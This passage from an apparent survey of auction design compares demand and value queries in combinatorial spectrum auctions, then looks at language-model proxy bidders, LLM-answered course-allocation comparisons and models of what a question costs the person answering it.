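But some allocations cannot be found with demand queries that price items separately. Soumalias and colleagues give an example with ten identical licences. Ann wants one and would pay 100 for it. Ben values *x* licences at 9*x* + *x*²/25, which makes nine worth 84.24 to him and ten worth 94. The best allocation gives one to Ann and nine to Ben, for a total value of 184.24. But Ben will never ask for nine, because each additional licence is worth slightly more to him than the one before. He wants all ten at any price below 9.40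 per licence and none at any higher price. An auctioneer who can award only bundles that bidders have asked for can therefore achieve a total value of at most 100, or 54% efficiency, however many prices they try. Asking Ben one value query, "What are nine worth to you?", raises efficiency to 100%.

Extra demand queries can make the outcome less efficient. The auctioneer knows only that a bundle is worth at least the price at which the bidder chose it, and counts it at that price. Suppose Ann values one licence at 400 but has chosen it only at prices up to 1.20. Ben values the same licence at 1.10 and once accepted it at a price of 1. The auctioneer now quotes Ann 401 for it, and she switches to a second licence, worth 2 to her, at a price of 1. The auctioneer counts a total of 2 for giving Ann the second licence and Ben the first, compared with 1.20 for leaving Ann with the first, and so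 chooses the new allocation. The true total value falls from 400 to 3.10.

### Demand queries first, value queries later

The hybrid auction in *Prices, Bids, Values* uses both demand queries and value queries. It starts with 20 rounds of ordinary clock prices, then 20 rounds of prices chosen with the models. If demand matches supply exactly in one of the model-guided rounds, the auction ends with an optimal allocation. Otherwise, up to 60 value queries follow, chosen much as in Brero and colleagues' loop.

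The first of these value queries is a "bridge bid", in which each bidder reports their true value for the bundle they would win if the auction stopped then. It prevents the kind of mistake that lost Ann her licence. Without it, efficiency in Multi-Region fell by 7.3 percentage points at the switch, and the auction needed about 20 value queries to recover.

The table gives average efficiency over 50 simulated auctions with 100 queries per bidder. The clock auctions here have no extra bids.

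| Simulation | Licences | Bidders | Hybrid | Bayesian, value queries only | Clock auction with models | Ordinary clock auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Synergy | 18 | 7 | 100% | not reported | 98.2% | 90.4% |
| Local Synergy | 18 | 6 | 99.96% | 99.6% | 91.6% | 82.6% |
| Single-Region | 29, of 3 kinds | 7 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Multi-Region | 42 kinds, 2 or 3 of each | 10 | 95.2% | 92.2% | 93.1% | 92.5% |

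In the first three simulations, the hybrid needed 42 queries, two of them value queries, to beat the final result of the clock auction with models. In Multi-Region, it needed 74. It beat the Bayesian auction's final result after 42 to 58 queries, depending on the simulation.

Multi-Region, the most realistic of the four, also shows how efficiency changes with the number of queries.

| Design | Queries per bidder | Efficiency in Multi-Region |
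|---|---|---|
| Clock auction with models | 50 | about 92.8% |
| Clock auction with models | 100 | 93.1% |
| Clock auction with models, plus extra bids | 201–300 | 93.7% |
| Hybrid | 70 | about 93.4% |
| Hybrid | 100 | 95.2% |
| Brero and colleagues' value-query auction | 500 | 96.4% |

Whether the later queries are worth asking depends on how much the goods are worth. The 2014 Canadian auction that Multi-Region is modeled on raised $5.27 billion, which Soumalias and colleagues treat as a low estimate of the total value. The hybrid's last 30 queries per bidder add about 1.8 percentage points of efficiency, or about $95 million at that value. With ten bidders, that is more than $300,000 per answer. The same improvement on a $200 coat would be worth $3.60, or 12 cents per question.

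The mixture may do better because it trains better models. Soumalias and colleagues trained models of a large Multi-Region bidder on 60 answers and tested them on bundles that the bidder would choose at various prices. The average error was 4.4% of a typical bundle's value after 40 demand queries and 20 random value queries, compared with 12.8% after demand queries alone and 23.6% after value queries alone. Demand queries show how bundles compare but leave the overall level of their values uncertain, and a few value queries settle that level.

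This can't be the whole explanation, because the mixture never gave the lowest average error in the other three simulations. In Local Synergy, demand queries alone produced the most accurate model of the bundles that a bidder would choose, yet the hybrid auction still beat the clock auction with models by more than eight points. The hybrid auction also benefits from choosing its value queries from a single allocation, which produces compatible bids, whereas the answers to a demand query usually leave some licences wanted by too many bidders and others by none.

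The order of the queries also affects efficiency. When Soumalias and colleagues put 80 value queries first and 20 demand queries last, efficiency in Local Synergy fell from 99.96% to 94.9%, and the closing demand queries added nothing. They did not finish this test for Multi-Region. They also fixed the switch after 40 queries in advance, and leave a rule for deciding when to switch during the auction to future work.

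### Asking for information instead of an immediate result

The model-based clock auction always quotes the prices that look most likely to end the auction. *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero, 2026) shows that this can waste rounds, which take considerable time in practice. Canada's 2014 auction took 108 rounds over 22 business days.

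Suppose Ann and Ben want the same item, and their values are 2 and 1 with probability 25%, 4 and 3 with probability 35%, or 6 and 5 with probability 40%. The auction ends when the price falls between the two values. A first price of 5 is the most likely to end it immediately, with a 40% chance. If it fails, both bidders have refused, which happens in both remaining cases, so the auctioneer can only try 3 next and then 1. This takes 1.85 rounds on average. A first price of 3.50 ends the auction immediately only 35% of the time, but if it fails, two refusals mean the values are 2 and 1, and two acceptances mean they are 6 and 5. The second price therefore always succeeds, and the average is 1.65 rounds.

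The gap grows without limit as the number of possible cases increases. The impatient method eliminates one case per round, while the informative method halves the number remaining, as the agents did for Ann and Ben's single item at the start. With 100 cases in Paul Tosta and colleagues' construction, the impatient method takes 34 rounds on average and the informative method takes at most 7.

FastCombo is a program trained on complete simulated auctions so that it could learn to give up an early success for information. It found the better opening in the small example. On a standard benchmark with 10 bidders and 12 items, however, an older Bayesian method that looks only one round ahead needed fewer rounds in three out of four settings (3.5 against 6.6 in one of them). FastCombo's clear advantage was in computing time, since the older method took roughly 300 to 900 times as long to choose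 its prices. Each bidder in the benchmark wanted a single bundle, and the auctioneer knew which one from the start, so it remains open whether planning ahead would save any questions in a spectrum auction.

### Payments and false answers

All these results assume that bidders answer truthfully. Whether they have reason to depends on what they pay. The standard rule, known as VCG after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, charges each winner for the value that their presence takes from everyone else:

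Ann's payment = (highest total the others could reach without Ann) − (total the others receive with Ann taking part).

Bidders cannot gain by lying under this rule when everybody reports a value for every bundle. In Brero and colleagues' auction, the auctioneer computes both totals from only the bundles that bidders have valued. Because answers influence later questions, a bidder in this auction can gain by answering falsely.

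The paper's example has two items and allows two queries per bidder. Ann values A at 2, B at 1.1 and the pair at 2. Ben values each item at 1 and the pair at 2. The random opening queries ask Ann about B and Ben about the pair, and the program uses the simple additive model. If Ann truthfully answers 1.1, the model estimates her value for A at 0, because it has no information about A, and her value for the pair at 1.1. Her next query must be about a new bundle. The predicted total value is 1.1 if she gets the pair and 1 if she gets A and Ben gets B, so the program asks her about the pair. She ends up with B at a price of 1 and gains 0.1.

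If Ann says 0.9 instead, the pair drops to 0.9 and the program asks her about A. She reports 2, wins A at a price of 1, and gains 1. Her lie also raises the total value from 2.1 to 3, because it corrects a bad choice of question. Brero and colleagues let bidders make such corrections openly by volunteering values for a limited number of bundles at the start, so Ann can tell the auctioneer what A is worth to her. To lie profitably, she would also have to predict which questions the program will ask, without seeing Ben's questions or answers.

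Ann might also try to reduce her payment by lowering the total that the others could reach without her. To guard against this, the program repeats its search with one bidder left out. When Ann is left out, it picks questions for the others using only their own models, which her answers cannot affect. In the hybrid auction, three out of every four value-query rounds after the bridge bid leave one bidder out in this way.

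Training the bidders' models jointly can save queries, but it would weaken this protection. Maruo and Kashima (2024), in *Efficient Preference Elicitation in Iterative Combinatorial Auctions with Many Participants*, use joint training so that one bidder's answers improve the predictions for similar bidders. This raises efficiency, especially when there are many bidders and few queries. But Soumalias and colleagues point out that it also gives each bidder a more direct way to influence rivals' models.

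Brero and colleagues prove that truthful answers are an equilibrium if a bidder's answers don't affect the total value the others could reach without that bidder, and if the auction finds the best allocation when everyone is truthful. The hybrid auction met the second condition in all 50 runs of Global Synergy and Single-Region and in 49 runs of Local Synergy. In Multi-Region, the most realistic case, it fell almost 5% short of the best allocation on average, so the proof does not apply there.

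The only evidence for that case is a test in which Brero and colleagues let one bidder exaggerate the value of bundles it was not going to win, using information that no real bidder would have. A large bidder gained 1,859 on average when truthful and between 1,838 and 1,883 when exaggerating to various degrees, differences well within the statistical noise. This is reassuring about one strategy used by one bidder at a time, but the test doesn't cover collusion between bidders, which VCG payments are known to permit.

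The demand queries have no such proof. Real clock auctions rely on activity rules, which forbid bids that contradict a bidder's earlier choices, and the hybrid could adopt them. Soumalias and colleagues also prove that a model cannot perfectly fit answers that no valuation is consistent with. This exposes inconsistent lies but would not catch a bidder who lies consistently.

When an auctioneer has only partial information, a winner can pay much less because of the type of question the auctioneer asked the losers, even if everyone is honest. In Multi-Region, the hybrid auction collected 28% of the highest possible total value as revenue, compared with 42% for the Bayesian auction. Brero and colleagues calculated that VCG payments based on complete valuations would also be 42%. The hybrid collects less because it asks fewer value queries and counts a bundle from a demand query only at the quoted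 price, which is low when competition is weak.

### What simulated bidders leave out

The simulated bidders answer every question exactly, but people make mistakes, and these may matter more than the differences between designs. Brero and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people answering demand queries considered only a few bundles they had picked beforehand, which lowered efficiency by 4% to 11%. By comparison, the hybrid leads its rivals in Multi-Region by two to three points.

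Soumalias and colleagues object that at least one of those experiments gave participants a formula for their values, which makes value queries easy and demand queries laborious. A telecoms firm has no such formula and may find it easier to compare licences at given prices than to say what each is worth. This is plausible, but they present it as an intuitive argument and did not measure the effort of answering either kind of query. Their claim that the hybrid reduces the mental load on bidders rests on this argument and on the number of queries. Bidders may not need to give exact values, though, since Brero and colleagues report that a later version of their auction accepts an upper and a lower limit for each value and remains about as efficient.

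The simulations also give the models an advantage they would lack in a real sale. Soumalias and colleagues tuned their networks' settings separately for each type of bidder in each simulation, using other bidders drawn from the same simulator. An auctioneer selling real licences has no practice bidders whose true values are known, and could tune the networks only on invented bidders or past bids.

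## How many exchanges does a proxy save by using ordinary language?

In simulated auctions of six everyday goods, proxy agents that opened with one question in ordinary language reached 75% efficiency after two exchanges per person, while a classical agent needed about ten. Huang and colleagues, who ran the auctions, describe this as five times fewer queries. But the saving depends heavily on the target. An agent that has to learn a person's values exactly does so sooner with classical questions. The simulated people were also probably easier to guess than real ones.

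The spectrum auction designs had to infer from bidders' answers which licences go well together, and even the quickest used about 40 questions per bidder. For household goods, much of this information is common knowledge. A language model's training text already covers the fact that a stylus is little use without a tablet and that a tablet costs a few hundred dollars, so a proxy agent built on such a model has a usable prior before it asks anything. It can also use an answer like "I only want the bikes", which Lahaie and Parkes' agent could not.

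### Four ways to use a language model

All the proxies in the experiment bid in Lahaie and Parkes' auction. The classical agent in that auction uses a fixed routine of demand and value queries to revise its draft list of bundles and values. Huang and colleagues replaced more and more of that routine with a language model.

Their *drop-in proxy* asks the same kinds of question as the classical agent, but the model decides which to ask next. In each round, the program gives the model a description of the sale, the current prices, the bundle on offer and the transcript so far. The model then declares the person satisfied, asks for the value of a bundle it picks, or puts the offer to the person as a demand query. If the person names a better bundle, the proxy asks what it is worth and adds it to the draft. It doesn't remove items one at a time to find the smallest bundle with the same value.

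The drop-in proxy can accept an offer without asking the person, whereas in the classical auction only the person can accept. Its prompt instructs the model to try at least three to five bundles first, but also to give "a high priority" to declaring the person satisfied. The proxy stops asking questions based on this hand-written instruction, without estimating what another answer would be worth.

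The *inferring proxy* also uses the model to guess, from the transcript, what the person would pay for each bundle they haven't valued. With six items, the model makes up to 63 guesses, none of which takes any of the person's time. The proxy leaves stated values unchanged and multiplies every guess by 0.75 before bidding.

Huang and colleagues apply this discount because a guess that is too high can raise the price of a bundle the person might otherwise have won, or make the person pay more than the bundle is worth. The second risk is serious because the auctioneer charges each winner their proxy's full bid. The discount keeps the person from overpaying if the guess is no more than a third too high. For example, if a bundle is worth $300 and the model guesses $400, the proxy bids $300 and the person breaks even.

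The discount can change who wins what only when some people have answered and others haven't, because if every bid were a guess, all bids would shrink in the same proportion. Suppose Ann has said that a scooter is worth $300 to her, and Ben's proxy has guessed, correctly, that it is worth $360 to him. After the discount, Ben's proxy bids $270, so Ann gets the scooter and $60 of value is lost. One value query to Ben would have prevented this.

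The payment rule can also leave people worse off when their proxies ask for exact values. If Ben's proxy asks him for the exact value and then wins, he pays $360 for something worth $360 and gains nothing. If the proxy wins with its discounted guess, he gains $90. Efficiency ignores payments, so the results do not reflect this difference. Huang and colleagues leave strategic answers to future work and assume that people answer their proxies truthfully, but under this rule Ben has an obvious reason to name a lower figure.

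The *open-question proxy* is the inferring proxy with an added first step, in which the model reads the description of the sale and writes the person a question in ordinary language. The answer goes into the transcript and informs every later guess and choice of question.

The *hybrid proxy* behaves like the open-question proxy for ten rounds and then switches to the classical routine. After the switch, it keeps its guesses but multiplies them by 0.95 each round, so they halve about every 13 or 14 rounds. Huang and colleagues picked the ten rounds and the 0.95 factor by trial during development. They chose ten rounds because the gains from the language model had visibly slowed by then.

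### The people in the simulation

The first sale offered electronics donated to a library (two sets of headphones, two iPads and two styluses), the second offered six jars of unusual preserves, and the third offered three electric scooters and three bicycles. Each sale had nine simulated people, who bid in groups of three. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, played both the proxies and the people.

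Four prompts produced each person. The model invented a reason for buying and some tastes, edited them for consistency, attached dollar values to a few bundles, and added rules for valuing the rest. One of the results is Cecilia, a digital artist. She would pay $120 for an Apple Pencil Pro, $470 for the Pencil with the cheaper iPad, and $720 for the Pencil with an iPad Air. Her rules take 20% off the combined value of two tools that do the same job and add 20% to 30% for items that work well together. (Her own figures don't follow the second rule, since $720 is just $600 for the iPad Air plus $120 for the Pencil.)

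The model then read the description and valued all 64 bundles. Cecilia's description doesn't mention the iPad Air with the older Apple Pencil, so the model reasoned that the older Pencil might be worth $80 to her, added $600, and took off 10% because it wasn't the Pro version, to get $612. If a bundle's value was lower than that of a smaller bundle it contained, the program raised it. The program stored the resulting values and treated them as the person's true values from then on.

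### Where the saving came from

The table gives the number of exchanges per person that each design needed to reach 75% efficiency, on average over the nine groups.

| Proxy | Who picks the questions | Bundles the person hasn't valued | Exchanges for 75% efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | fixed routine | no guess | about 10 |
| Drop-in | language model | no guess | about 10 |
| Inferring | language model | guess, less 25% | 4 |
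| Open-question | language model, after one open question | guess, less 25% | 2 |

Letting the language model pick the questions saved no exchanges by itself. Guessing the unstated values saved about six, and asking the open question saved two more. In the spectrum simulations, nearly all of the gain came from choosing the questions well, but there were 100 questions per bidder to choose. When an agent asks only two or four, most bundles remain unvalued whichever questions it picks, so what it assumes about those bundles matters more.

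The classical agent starts slowly because it bids nothing on a bundle until it has found an entry for its list. With six items, finding the first entry can take eight exchanges: a demand query, a value query about the bundle the person names, and up to six more as the agent removes items one by one. After ten exchanges, the auctioneer may therefore have little more than one bundle per person to work with.

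An inferring proxy has an estimated value for every bundle from the first round onward. Many of these estimates will be wrong, but as with Ann and Ben's single item, the errors only worsen the allocation if they change who gets what. A rough guess is enough to give the stylus to the artist and the headphones to someone else. The open question helps because the sale description lists the goods but doesn't identify which of the three bidders is the artist.

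Huang and colleagues' curve probably understates the saving a little. For each number of exchanges, they took the efficiency at the first round in which the count had passed that number, which gives an agent credit for questions it had not yet asked. The classical agent gains more from this because its rounds can use eight exchanges, while a language-model round typically uses one or two.

### Why the classical agent learns exact values sooner

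To see how well the proxies learn a person's values, Huang and colleagues also ran the auction with a single bidder. In every round, the auctioneer proposed that the person receive no items and priced each bundle at its value in the proxy's draft. A person who values some bundle above its draft value will ask for it, so the questions continue until the draft no longer undervalues any bundle.

Over the first 50 exchanges, the hybrid had the more accurate draft in all three sales, but the classical agent reached zero error about ten steps earlier. Huang and colleagues say this is because the language model sometimes wastes queries and because questions in ordinary language are better for approximating values than for learning them exactly.

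Their second reason is that the answers contain few exact values. If Cecilia says that she would pay $120 for the Pencil and more with an iPad, the proxy can improve its estimate for most of the 64 bundles, but it has the exact value of only one. To be sure of the whole list, it needs value queries to get an exact figure for every entry and an accepted demand query to confirm that no entry is missing.

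Guesses can also be too high. The classical agent's list can only be too low, because every entry is a value the person has stated, and demand queries find whatever is too low. They are much worse at finding a guess that is too high. Suppose a bundle is worth $300 and the model guesses $500, which becomes a bid of $375. At a price of $375 the person doesn't ask for the bundle, and if the auctioneer never offers it, the mistake stays in the draft. The hybrid's gradual discount corrects this slowly. Five rounds after the switch, the bid has fallen to $290, so the person asks for the bundle and the proxy can learn that it is worth $300.

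When Huang and colleagues ran the three-person auctions to the end, the hybrid kept its early lead and, like the classical agent, eventually reached the allocation with the highest total value. The slower finish hardly matters to someone willing to answer only a few questions. It would matter more if the agent had to justify its choice, or if the goods were worth as much as radio spectrum.

### How far "five times fewer" can be trusted

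The factor of five compares ten exchanges with two at a single, modest level of efficiency, 75%. When Ann and Ben competed for one item at the start, and each was equally likely to value it at any amount from 0 to 100, a coin toss already gave 75% efficiency. A random division of six items among three people might do worse, but Huang and colleagues' curve starts at one exchange, so it doesn't show how well the proxies would do by guessing from the item descriptions alone. We therefore cannot tell how much of the 75% comes from the two answers and how much from the proxies' initial guesses.

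The comparison also gives a prior to only one side. The classical agent starts from an empty list and treats a tablet as worthless until told otherwise. A simple program that looked up and added shop prices would also have a prior, without using language. If Huang and colleagues had included such a program, we could separate the benefit of understanding sentences from the benefit of knowing roughly what things cost.

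A more serious doubt is that one model, GPT-4o mini, wrote Cecilia's description, valued her bundles, answered on her behalf and guessed her values. Her description justifies the $120 for the Pencil as matching retail prices, which the same model would also fall back on when guessing. A real artist might offer $40 because her old stylus still works, or $200 because she has a deadline on Friday. The model's tendencies, such as taking off 10% for an inferior version, may also affect both the valuations and the guesses, making the guesses look better than they would with people.

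Huang and colleagues checked their simulated people in two ways. They gave the same descriptions to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, which produced values broadly similar to GPT-4o mini's. They also added items to a bundle one at a time and then removed them, asking for the bundle's value ten times at each step. The ten answers at each step varied little, and the values rose as the bundle grew and fell as it shrank. These checks show that the preferences are coherent and aren't specific to one company's model.

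The agreement between the two models doesn't show that the simulated preferences resemble those of real people. Both models were given the same detailed description, including dollar amounts and percentage discounts, so their agreement is not surprising. If anything, it suggests that the simulated people are easy to predict, because any competent model that has the gist of a description can fill in the rest similarly. A better test of the proxies would pair a person simulated by GPT with a Gemini proxy, or use real people.

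### How much one exchange can contain

The count of two exchanges also depends on counting an open question as equal to a value query. The simulated person had to reply in one sentence, but the prompt told the proxy to "get to dollar values" and to be strategic about which items it mentioned, and its questions often had several parts. In the preserves sale, it asked one person which kinds they liked and what they would bid for a jar or for several. The person named two jars and said they would bid up to $10 for one and $17 for both.

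An answer from the transport sale gave even more information. The person wanted only two bicycles, the Schwin Suburban and the Titan Escape 3, would pay about $850 for the two, and had no interest in the scooters. Taken literally, this answer gives the values of 32 of the 64 bundles. The 16 with neither of these bicycles are worth nothing, and the 16 with both are worth about $850. The other 32 contain exactly one of them, so two more numbers would complete the valuation.

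A value query about the same pair would have revealed that it was worth $850 but would not have ruled out the scooters. The classical agent might have needed eight exchanges to learn that the pair was worth $850 and that the other four items added nothing to it. A comparison query would have yielded one bit. All of these count as exchanges, although they carry very different amounts of information.

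Open answers also vary in how much they tell the proxy. Cecilia gave one price, $120 for the Pencil, and said vaguely that she would consider bundles with an iPad "if they enhance my digital art experience". The proxy still had to guess what an iPad was worth to her, which is the largest amount in her valuation. A designer who measures effort only by the number of exchanges will always prefer broad questions with several parts, however hard they are to answer. The five-to-one ratio is therefore a fair measure of how often the proxy interrupted the person, but a poor measure of how much the person had to tell it.

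### One written description in place of twenty comparisons

Another simulation varied the length of the answer. Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, simulated students choosing five courses out of 25, which allows 53,130 schedules. Business schools such as Wharton use Course Match, a system in which students enter a value for each course and adjustments for pairs of courses that go well or badly together. Students find this form difficult and make mistakes, so an improved version trains a model on each student's entries and then asks the student to compare pairs of schedules.

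In Soumalias and colleagues' design, students fill in the form and then describe their preferences once in their own words, and a language model answers the comparison queries for them.

1. The program trains ten neural networks on the student's form. They agree where the form is informative and differ where it isn't.
2. It picks two networks at random, finds the schedule that each one rates highest, and asks the language model which of the two schedules the student would prefer.
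3. The language model lists the courses in both schedules, goes through the preferences, helpful combinations and overlaps in the student's text, and chooses one.
4. The program adjusts the networks to fit the answer and returns to the second step, about 300 times in all.

The language model gets only about 72% of the comparisons right, so the training method has to tolerate wrong answers. Soumalias and colleagues use an error measure that limits the influence of any single answer. They prove that if mistakes are equally likely on every comparison and more than half of the answers are correct, the student's true values still give the best fit. The gain from the 300 answers was 19.3% with this measure, compared with 8.3% with the standard one.

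That 19.3% is the average increase in the value of the student's schedule over the one chosen from the form alone. The student was better off in 74% of the runs. In the same simulator, the earlier system gained 14.2% by asking students to answer 20 comparison queries themselves. The 95% confidence interval for the new method runs from about 13% to 26%, which includes the older system's result, so the difference between the two is uncertain.

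Soumalias and colleagues also shortened the text, with the following results.

| What the student adds to the form | Comparisons the language model gets right | Gain over the form alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 comparison answers | not used | 14.2% |
| Full description | 72.3% | 19.3% |
| About 180 words | 71.7% | 10.4% |
| About 80 words | 68.0% | 6.5%, not statistically significant |

All three descriptions count as one exchange, but the shortest produces only a third of the gain of the longest. The sample full description is around 500 words long. Nisan and Segal's typist, who enters 200 characters a minute, would need about 15 minutes to type it, in addition to the time spent on the form. A student who would write only 80 words might do better to answer the 20 comparisons.

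The full description is more complete than most students would give without being asked about their preferences. Another language model wrote it from the student's true values, under instructions to withhold only the numbers, to mention every group of courses that overlap or go well together, and to "leave nothing out". The sample does contain a mistake, since it lists four overlapping courses and then warns against taking "all five".

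These results are more reassuring than Huang and colleagues' about using one model for both roles. Soumalias and colleagues mainly used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, both to write the descriptions and to answer the comparisons. When Llama wrote and ChatGPT answered, the gain was 21.7%, compared with 20.7% when ChatGPT did both and 19.3% when Llama did both. The courses were also identified only by number, so the answering model had to infer a student's tastes from the text and could not use general knowledge about which courses people like.

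For the same reason, 300 answers cannot contain more about the student than the text does. They put the same information into a form that the allocation program can use. Soumalias and colleagues' test with artificial answers suggests that this limits the gain. When they replaced the language model with a program that gave correct answers 70% of the time and made its mistakes at random, the gain was 26.5%. With the real model, which was right slightly more often, the gain was only 19.3%, probably because its mistakes follow a pattern. If the text calls a combination "suboptimal" without saying how bad it is, the model may misjudge every schedule that contains it. Asking the model again will not help, but asking the student one more question would.

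Small differences in accuracy matter a great deal in this range. With artificial answers that were 60% correct, the gain fell to 4.3%, and at 55% the student ended up 14% worse off than with the form alone. Better models would help, since OpenAI's o1 answered over 80% of the comparisons correctly in a short trial, but Soumalias and colleagues stopped the trial because of the price. Each student's 300 comparisons used about 100,000 input tokens and nearly as many output tokens, so the school has to pay for these questions even though the student doesn't have to answer them.

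Part of the 19.3% also comes from repairing badly completed forms. When the simulated students' mistakes were scaled down by half, the gain shrank to 3.9%, too small to distinguish from zero. Soumalias and colleagues also gave every course unlimited places, so students did not compete with each other. Their experiment therefore measures how well a proxy chooses for one person, whereas Huang and colleagues' proxies bid against each other.

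### Larger sales and later designs

The inferring proxy queries its language model about every possible bundle, which is practical for 63 bundles but not for the million or so that twenty items allow. Huang's (2024) thesis on the same designs, *LLM-based Proxies for Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Auctions*, limits the guesses to smaller bundles. Twenty items form only 1,350 bundles of one, two or three. With this limit, the number of guesses grows polynomially with the number of items, and Huang reports that efficiency stays high. However, the proxy cannot anticipate a bonus that appears only when a larger set is complete, like the one that Blum and colleagues' collector would pay for.

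Designers of larger sales also have to decide whether guesses should count as bids. In Brero and colleagues' spectrum auction, predictions help to choose the questions, but the final allocation depends only on values that bidders have reported. *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026) takes the same approach to markets in which large investors trade whole portfolios. A model picks the queries, while the allocation uses only the investors' reports and the minimum values that follow from them. Leaving guesses out of the allocation rules out the overpayment that Huang and colleagues' discount only makes less likely. It also gives up most of the early saving, because the drop-in proxy, which likewise bid only on what people had told it, was no faster than the classical agent.

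Asking more questions is more worthwhile when the same preferences will guide many decisions. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), which builds on recent work with language models as proxies, aims to learn a preference function that planners can reuse as the set of possible transplant policies changes. Eight extra questions are a heavy burden for the sale of one scooter, but a light one if the answers will be used for years. A small error also does more harm when every later decision repeats it.

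Huang and colleagues say the next step is to run experiments with human bidders. Researchers have already tested related methods on people. In *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025), participants wrote short descriptions of their tastes. Those in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li and colleagues, 2025) answered a language model's open-ended questions. Neither experiment asked people to bid on bundles.

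## What does a question cost the person who answers it?

Most models of elicitation cost assume what a question costs the person answering it, and few test that assumption on people. An agent that assigns every question the same fixed cost will stop asking at a different point from one that counts the person's thinking time, or the delay while a task waits for an answer.

### What the models charge for

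Suppose a haulage firm is considering a bid for one extra delivery, and its proxy agent asks the dispatcher, "What is the least you would charge for it?" The answer is a single number that takes a second to type.

Parkes (2005), in *Auction design with costly preference elicitation*, assigns this question the same fixed cost as any other. Kress and Boutilier instead base the cost on how precise the answer must be. A choice among *k* possible answers takes log₂ *k* bits, so a yes or no takes one bit and a whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,023 takes ten. They include the expected cost of these bits when they choose an auction's price thresholds. Hudson and Sandholm use a similar idea in their bound-approximation queries, which require only a little more effort at a time.

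Both charges leave out most of the dispatcher's work. Larson and Sandholm (2004), in *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, use the same kind of example to show why. To value the delivery, the dispatcher has to find the cheapest set of routes with it and the cheapest set without it, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case. The answer to "Would you do it for $400?" is only one bit, but finding it may take nearly as much route planning as finding the exact figure. Larson and Sandholm therefore charge for each step of working out a value.

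*When Should AI Agents Ask* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) applies a penalty for interrupting the dispatcher, another for the time spent answering, and another for every period the delivery remains unfinished. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) applies a penalty of one unit per question, plus up to two more if the question is hard to read or unnecessary.

| Model | What it charges for | Basis for the amounts |
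|---|---|---|
| Parkes | each question, at a fixed price | assumed |
| Kress and Boutilier | each bit of an answer | assumed |
| Larson and Sandholm | each step of working out a value | assumed |
| Wang and colleagues | interruption, answering, searching records and delay | assumed |
| Zhang and colleagues | each question, plus reading effort and avoidability | assumed weights, with a check of the resulting rankings by two people |

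None of the five measured how long people took to answer, or what they would have paid to avoid a question.

### A price per question or a fixed budget

A designer who doesn't know what price to put on each question can limit the number of questions instead. Parkes studies both approaches, and an example with one item at a fixed price shows how they differ.

Suppose an item costs 5, and each question costs 0.05 and halves the range in which the person's value for the item may lie. If that value is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 7, it averages 5.50, so without asking, the proxy agent would buy. One answer would leave a range 1.5 wide, with a midpoint anywhere from 4.75 to 6.25. The agent would decide not to buy only if that midpoint were below 5, which happens one time in six and avoids an average loss of 0.125. The value of information is therefore about 0.021, less than the question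 costs.

Now suppose the range is 3 to 8. The average is still 5.50, but one answer would bring the midpoint below 5 in 30% of cases and save 0.375 on average when it did. The question is worth 0.113, so the agent asks. Parkes gives a general formula for the value of *m* questions, provided that *m* is large enough for the answers to change the decision:

value = Δ(1 − γ − α^*m*)² / (8(1 − α^*m*)).

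Here Δ is the width of the range, α is the fraction of it that remains after each answer, and γ is the distance between the price and the midpoint, as a share of half the width. The formula gives the following values for the two ranges.

| Questions | Value, range 4 to 7 | Value, range 3 to 8 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.113 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.252 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.126 | 0.325 | 0.15 |
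| 4 | 0.146 | 0.363 | 0.20 |

If each question costs 0.05, the gain from asking never exceeds the cost for the narrower range, while three questions is best for the wider one. If the proxy instead has a budget of three questions, each is free to ask until the budget runs out. Parkes points out that, with only one item on offer, the proxy then has no reason to save any questions and uses them all. For the wider range, it therefore asks three questions, as it would at 0.05 each. For the narrower range, answering three questions costs the person 0.15 for a gain of 0.126.

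For any single decision, then, a suitable budget can have the same effect as a price per question. The two differ when an agent makes many decisions, because a price shifts questions towards the decisions where they help most, while a fixed budget for each decision treats them all alike. A budget shared across several items works more like a price, because each question about one item leaves one fewer for the others. A budget also limits the worst case. An agent that follows a price may have good reason to ask twenty questions about one difficult purchase, but the person may still resent it.

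The table also shows that the returns to questions can increase, whereas they diminished for Ann and Ben. With the narrower range, the first question adds 0.021 and the second adds 0.066, because a single answer can rarely move the midpoint past the price. If questions cost 0.03 each, an agent that looked only one question ahead would ask none, although two questions together would add 0.087 and cost 0.06.

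### Why a rising price saves effort

According to the classical revelation principle, any outcome that an auction can reach in equilibrium is also possible if every bidder reports a full and honest valuation at the start, because the auctioneer's program can then play the original auction on the bidders' behalf. The principle lets theorists focus on sealed bids, but it assumes that bidders know their valuations and can report them without effort.

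In what Parkes calls an incremental revelation mechanism, bidders answer questions that narrow the bounds on their values, such as "Is this pair worth at least $100 to you?" The auctioneer can choose an outcome without knowing any value exactly. Parkes proves that if an auction reaches an outcome in equilibrium when answering takes effort, a mechanism of this type can reach the same outcome with truthful answers, and bidders reveal exactly as much as in the original auction.

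The proof places a proxy agent between each bidder and the original auction. The agent plays the bidder's equilibrium strategy. When the next move depends on something the agent doesn't know, it asks the bidder only enough to choose that move. Truthful answers make the agent follow the equilibrium strategy, which was already the bidder's best one after allowing for the effort of working out values. Answering truthfully is therefore best for the bidder too.

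The agent has to know which questions are worth the effort of answering. Parkes assumes that bidders can describe, without effort, how much work each type of question takes and how they are likely to answer. This is easier to believe than that they can state all their values without effort. A London bus company bidding for routes could plausibly explain how it calculates its costs, but not work them out for every combination of thousands of routes.

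An ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, fits this pattern well. Suppose Ann knows an item is worth between 2 and 7 to her, Ben knows it is worth exactly 8 to him, and Cara knows it is worth between 11 and 15 to her. Ann's and Ben's agents have both dropped out by the time the price passes 8, and Cara wins at about that price. Ann and Cara never have to work out their exact values, which are 4 and 12. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, they would have to, because their agents would need the exact figures to bid their true values.

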